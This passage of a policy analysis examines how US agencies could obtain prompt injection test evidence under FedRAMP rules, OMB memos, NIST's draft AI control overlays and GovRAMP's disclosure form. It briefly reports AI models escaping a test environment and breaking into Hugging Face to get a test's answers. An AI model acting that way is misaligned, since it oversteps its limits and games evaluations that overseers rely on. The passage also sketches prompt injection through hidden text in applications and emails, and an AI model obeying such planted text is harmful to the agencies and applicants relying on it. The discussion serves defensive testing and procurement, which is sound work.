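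FedRAMP changed the wording of its rule between the May preview and the final version. The preview followed the language of the Act and barred agencies from placing "additional security requirements" on certified services. The final version replaced "security requirements" with "information or materials", although its title is still "No Additional Security Requirements". Read literally, the preview would have stopped an agency from demanding a new safeguard, while the final rule stops it from demanding a document. FedRAMP also moved the duty to notify it from a separate rule into the exception, and dropped a line that obliged agencies to base their decisions on the existing package. The Act still requires agencies to use existing assessments "to the extent practicable".

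### A benefits tool

Suppose an agency hires a contractor to build a tool on a model from a FedRAMP-certified service. The tool reads benefits applications and supporting documents, and recommends whether to approve each application. An applicant could hide text in a bank statement instructing the model to recommend approval, and the agency wants to know how often this would work. If caseworkers rely on the recommendations as a principal basis for their decisions, M-25-21 presumes the use is high-impact.

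The agency can start with published documents. M-26-04 requires it to request a model, system or data card, which may include results for prompt injection. But the memo does not require the developer to include those results, and any published figures would describe the developer's tests rather than this tool. The agency can also check the FedRAMP package for penetration tests and red-team exercises. The rule on questions about certification data appears to let the agency ask whether the testers used hostile documents, though this is an interpretation.

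M-25-22 entitles an agency to contract terms that give it access for its own evaluation, or detailed results if the vendor does the testing. The contractor that builds a tool is easier to ask for this than the provider of the certified service underneath. A tool built for one agency's operations is probably outside FedRAMP's scope under M-24-15, so the rule limiting additional security requirements would apply only to the certified service. On that interpretation, the agency could freely require the contractor to attack the finished tool and report the results.

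Demanding the model provider's own test results is harder to reconcile with the rule. Read literally, the rule covers such a demand, and would even cover insisting on the model cards that OMB tells agencies to request. The rule could be read more narrowly, because FedRAMP's note ties it to the presumption of adequacy, which concerns security assessments. That reading would exempt evidence about accuracy or bias, but it helps less with prompt injection results, which are security evidence. The agency could instead ask the provider to share the results voluntarily. A separate rule requires agencies to notify FedRAMP after "requesting" extra material, which suggests that a request, unlike a demand, needs no finding of demonstrable need.

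The agency can also test the tool itself, and nothing in FedRAMP's rules for agencies prevents this. OMB requires testing before deployment, and an agency without access to the model must use other methods, such as querying the service and observing its outputs. The agency could prepare sample applications, hide instructions in copies of them and count how often the tool's recommendation changes. It should try each attack many times, as NIST did in its 2025 exercise. These tests provide the most relevant evidence available because they cover the tool's actual documents and settings. But they require staff who can design good attacks, and the results may no longer hold once the provider changes the model. M-25-22 asks agencies only to consider requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components.

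If the agency still needs the provider's results, it can use the exception. The agency head or a delegate would record why the need is demonstrable, for example because the tool reads documents from strangers and M-25-21 requires testing, and then notify FedRAMP. Whether that is enough is open to interpretation, because OMB's example refers to "specific legal requirements" and M-25-21 is a policy memo that does not name prompt injection. However, the Act leaves the finding to the agency head, and the rule requires the agency to notify FedRAMP, not to get its approval.

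The exception allows the agency to demand test results, but a provider that has never run the tests has none to provide, and the agency may have to pay for the testing. Other agencies may not benefit, because under M-24-15 the FedRAMP Director decides whether one agency's extra needs justify further FedRAMP work on the shared package. If the Director declines, the next agency to build on the same model may have to make its own case.

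## Proposals to add AI-specific requirements

Agencies would have to make fewer such cases if FedRAMP itself collected evidence about AI risks. NIST has a framework for managing those risks and is adapting the SP 800-53 controls to AI. GovRAMP, which runs a program like FedRAMP for state and local governments, is working on the same problem. So far, FedRAMP has not turned any of this work into a requirement.

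### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Its four functions are to decide who is responsible for AI risks and under what policies (govern), identify the risks that arise where an organization plans to use a system (map), assess them (measure) and act on them (manage).

In July 2024, NIST applied the framework to generative AI in a companion document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. The profile defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for managing them. In SAFE-AI, Kressel and colleagues credit the list to the AI RMF itself, but the definitions come from the profile, which NIST published 18 months after the framework.

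At least three of the 12 risks overlap with FedRAMP's work. "Information security" includes prompt injection, "data privacy" includes leaks of personal data, and "value chain and component integration" includes poorly vetted suppliers. Most of the others, such as hateful content, bias and environmental damage, have little to do with protecting an agency's data.

One AI-specific risk is confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model states confidently. NIST attributes it to the way models predict likely next words, since a likely sentence may be untrue. Suppose a claims examiner asks an assistant to summarize a medical file, and the summary includes a diagnosis that isn't in the file. Every SP 800-53 control could be working. The examiner has permission to open the file, encryption protects the connection, the log records the request, and nobody has altered the file. Even output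 filtering under SI-15 would probably miss the error, because a medical summary is supposed to contain diagnoses. Finding such errors would require running the assistant on files with known contents and counting the details in its summaries that aren't in them. M-25-21 requires testing before deployment for high-impact uses, but FedRAMP's baselines contain no test of this kind.

FedRAMP could not add the AI RMF to a baseline as it stands. NIST expects each organization to fit a profile to its own "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources", so two providers could follow the framework and do quite different things. The framework also describes outcomes and suggests actions, but sets no test that a service can fail. Its focus on outcomes need not rule it out, since the KSIs are outcomes too. But a provider can demonstrate a KSI from its own systems, while the harm from an invented diagnosis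 depends on what the examiner does with it. FedRAMP would also have to widen its scope beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability, and then find reliable tests in a field where NIST, in the profile, described the science of AI measurement and safety as "generally immature".

### NIST's control overlays

An overlay would fit FedRAMP better because it starts from SP 800-53. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls from the catalog, modify them, add guidance and set their parameters. The AI overlays would also have much the same scope as FedRAMP. The project's main page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, gives their focus as confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they could address the hostile email but not the invented diagnosis.

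NIST (2025) announced the project on August 14, 2025, with a concept paper that proposed five use cases:

- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a large language model;
- predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies, for example by screening résumés;
- a single AI agent, which plans and acts with limited human supervision;
- several agents working together;
- security controls for AI developers.

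A chatbot that only answers questions belongs in the first group. The assistant in the email example searches records and sends messages, so the overlay for single agents may suit it better.

NIST began with the overlay for predictive AI and released an annotated outline of it in January 2026 (NIST, 2026). The outline is built around two examples, predicting when equipment will fail and screening job candidates. NIST assumes that the organization has already implemented its moderate baseline, and the overlay covers only the controls that address risks specific to predictive AI. Class C is the FedRAMP class closest to that baseline. A Class B service doesn't have to implement SI-10 or AC-06, two of the controls that NIST assumes are in place. NIST asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls to assume.

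The outline covers 11 controls and enhancements. One of them, RA-05 on vulnerability monitoring and scanning, has a blank for how often an organization scans. NIST proposes to fill it by requiring scans when the organization deploys the system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals that the organization sets according to risk. In the discussion that accompanies the control, NIST adds that existing tools may not cover some parts of AI systems, such as machine learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries and model files, and that organizations should consider how to adapt their tools to these parts.

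If the generative AI overlay took the same approach, a provider that replaced the model behind its chatbot would have to scan again. But the scan could still consist only of checking the software libraries for known flaws, because the adapted text doesn't require providers to test how the model responds to a hostile document.

NIST doesn't reword the requirement in any of the 11 examples, and it fills in a parameter only in RA-05. The rest of the tailoring is new discussion, which explains a control without adding requirements.

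Some of this advice would help with the email attack. Under AC-06, NIST writes that least privilege applies to AI agents as well as people, so it clearly covers the assistant. NIST also includes SC-07 (10), on preventing data from being smuggled out, which FedRAMP requires only at Class D. It suggests testing whether an attacker could plant data that helps extract more. Other advice suits predictive systems better than chatbots. Under SI-03 (08), NIST recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as programs check for database commands. This is useful for sensor readings, which should never contain commands, but it would probably miss the instructions in a hostile email.

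NIST listed nearly 50 more controls for possible inclusion but had not yet adapted them. They include input validation (SI-10), penetration testing (CA-08) and output filtering (SI-15). FedRAMP leaves SI-15 out of every baseline. AC-04, which could stop the assistant from sending records out, is not on the list, though NIST described the list as incomplete. NIST also invited reviewers to propose controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

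NIST planned to publish drafts of an overview and the predictive AI overlay by the end of June 2026, followed by the other volumes during 2026 and 2027. It aimed to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". In early December 2026, the NIST project page listed no finished overlay. It linked to the concept paper and the January outline, but not to a public draft of any volume.

On October 20, NIST renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" (COSIS). An executive order of September 29 requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST has not changed earlier documents. SI is also SP 800-53's code for the system and information integrity family, as in SI-10, so readers of the new overlays will need to distinguish the two meanings.

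### GovRAMP's disclosure form

GovRAMP has moved faster by seeking fewer new requirements. Its task force has about 100 members from companies and public bodies, and technology and security officials from five states guide the work. According to GovRAMP's *AI Security Task Force*, the group builds on SP 800-53 and the AI RMF and does not intend to create a new framework.

The AI Self-Reporting Addendum gives providers a standard way to disclose a product's AI functions, how they govern those functions, and what risks they know of. The AI Provider Questions Guide helps governments ask how a provider uses their data, whether they can control the AI features, and which security controls the customer is responsible for.

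Providers fill in the addendum themselves. A provider that has never tested for prompt injection may have no known risk to report, so a blank answer could mean that the product is safe or that it has not been tested. The form is still useful to a buyer, who might not otherwise realize that an existing product now contains a language model.

GovRAMP's 2026 plan also included marking AI products in its public lists and requiring providers to report generative AI as a change. The reporting requirement would give providers less discretion than FedRAMP's rules, which let the provider decide how significant a change is and don't mention AI in any category. GovRAMP largely depends on NIST for more demanding requirements. It planned to develop AI overlays through the end of the year, in line with NIST's evolving guidance.

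### How AI requirements could enter FedRAMP

The first route is to revise the Rev5 baseline, for example by adding SI-15 to Class C or extending SC-07 (10) to it. In a spring 2026 proposal, FedRAMP wrote that it would carry changes in NIST's catalog into its baselines without its own public comment period, since they directly reflect NIST's decisions. That exemption probably wouldn't apply to an overlay, which leaves the catalog unchanged. FedRAMP also intended to copy only each control's family, name and ID from NIST, leaving out the discussion, where most of NIST's AI advice appears. NIST may not finish the overlays before new Rev5 certifications end in June 2027.

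FedRAMP could also once have added AI-specific requirements through its own guidance on individual controls. For example, it might have used its guidance on SI-10 to require providers to treat emails and retrieved documents as inputs. In June 2026, FedRAMP removed nearly all of this guidance, much of which dated from an earlier approval process and followed practices that the defense and homeland security departments had set for their own systems. FedRAMP argued that these "hidden requirements" mostly did not improve security, and that they pushed commercial providers toward older, government-specific methods that sometimes made them less secure.

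The remaining material will mainly be tips for confusing cases. A tip about emails could help a willing provider, but providers would not have to follow it. The overlays face a similar obstacle because FedRAMP has just stopped assigning most fixed values, including the kind NIST proposes for RA-05.

New KSIs would apply to the providers that matter most in the long run. One might read: "The service's resistance to instructions in untrusted content is persistently tested." But FedRAMP has been shortening the list. The May preview's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut from 60 indicators to 46, partly because FedRAMP moved ten into its general rules. FedRAMP does revise the controls it maps to each indicator. On October 13, it added SI-10 and SC-07 (10) to the indicator on restricting network traffic, but it did not change the indicator's wording, so providers have nothing new to demonstrate.

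The last route is an amendment to the Consolidated Rules, which apply to both certification types. FedRAMP intends to keep these rules in force until December 31, 2028. According to its *Changelog* (2026), FedRAMP will make as few changes as possible, except to fix typos, clear up confusion or make "urgent critical updates". However, it has also changed some obligations. In October, it changed a rule on KSI metrics from mandatory to recommended for Class B. Providers are more likely to object to a new obligation than to a lighter one, but FedRAMP could plausibly treat an attack on an AI service used by agencies as urgent.

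FedRAMP has more freedom at Class D because it is still designing the 20x version. It published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot on October 15, and could ask AI companies in that pilot for prompt injection results before deciding whether to ask everyone. It has shown no sign of planning this. None of the 33 requests for comment that FedRAMP listed between April 2025 and early December 2026 mentioned AI in its title.

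### Whether an overlay would bind 20x providers

An overlay would probably not bind 20x providers by itself. This is an inference, because neither NIST nor FedRAMP appears to have addressed the question. FedRAMP lists SP 800-53 controls beside each KSI only as "related", so an overlay that changed one of those controls would not change the KSI. An assessor might consult the overlay when judging a provider's evidence, but a provider that ignored it could still satisfy the KSI.

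An overlay would not automatically bind Rev5 providers either. NIST says organizations tailor and apply the controls in its outline "on an as-needed basis". FedRAMP would have to adopt an overlay before it became a condition of certification.

Agencies could adopt the overlays without waiting for FedRAMP, but mainly for their own responsibilities, such as deciding which mailboxes an assistant may open. They could not easily impose an overlay on the provider. Besides limiting the extra materials agencies can demand, FedRAMP requires them to let certified services follow its rules. If an agency's own security findings conflict with the certification package, the agency must work with FedRAMP to resolve the difference.

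### Objections to new requirements

Providers already find certification expensive. The law firm Wiley's alert *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* reports that providers and others complained that the original process took too much time and too many resources. A new requirement for AI could add the cost of specialist testers. FedRAMP could limit that cost by applying the requirement only to services whose models read outside content or take actions, so that an ordinary database provider would pay nothing extra. Without the requirement, an agency that builds a benefits tool on such a model has to pay for the tests itself.

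FedRAMP has also shown little sympathy for complaints about cost when it considers a threat serious. At a conference in July 2026, its director, Pete Waterman, discussed companies that say they lack the resources to fix a known, exploitable vulnerability within days. "I don't want you in the federal marketplace", he said of such companies, according to Nextgov's *After Hugging Face breach, FedRAMP chief tells slow-to-patch vendors to stay out* (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that several of its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

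Waterman was talking about attacks carried out by AI, which can threaten any cloud service, not attacks on AI services. His remedy was faster patching, and he announced no new requirements for AI products. Under FedRAMP's rules, providers should start reducing the risk from the most serious internet-facing vulnerabilities within two or four days. Patching works when engineers can identify and correct a flaw in the software. A patch can sometimes block a particular prompt injection, as Microsoft's did with EchoLeak, but it doesn't remove a model's general tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

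A more awkward objection is that requiring a new kind of test could delay certification, which GSA set out in August 2025 to speed up for AI services, so agencies might lose access to better products or keep using older ones. FedRAMP could instead certify a service first and set a later deadline for the test results, much as it already certifies 20x services that lack the required history. Agencies would bear some risk in the meantime, as they do now, when there is no deadline.

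Critics could also object that much of this work already exists. NIST writes that organizations can manage AI risk with "methods similar to those required for any type of software", and M-25-21 already requires agencies to test high-impact uses. The overlay format partly addresses this concern because it builds on the moderate baseline and focuses on what AI changes. Six of the 11 worked examples in NIST's outline are outside that baseline. Agency testing would only partly overlap with a FedRAMP test because each agency sets up the product differently. M-25-21's practices also don't apply to the many everyday chatbot uses that are not high-impact.

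Rapid obsolescence is the hardest of the four concerns to answer. FedRAMP dropped its AI benchmarks in 2024 because they would soon be out of date, and a fixed list of hostile prompts would age at least as badly, since developers could train their models to resist exactly those prompts. NIST's schedule adds to the concern because its overlays for generative AI and agents may not be final until 2027, more than a year after the first AI chatbots earned 20x certifications.

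FedRAMP could avoid some of this by specifying the evidence it requires and letting providers choose the attacks. It could require a provider to test its service against current attacks after each significant model change, and to publish the methods and success rates to its agency customers. It would not need to set a passing score, which providers might treat as a target, as they did FedRAMP's old 30-day intervals. However, a provider could choose easy attacks. An independent assessor would have to judge whether the attacks were realistic, and few assessors may yet have the skill to do so.
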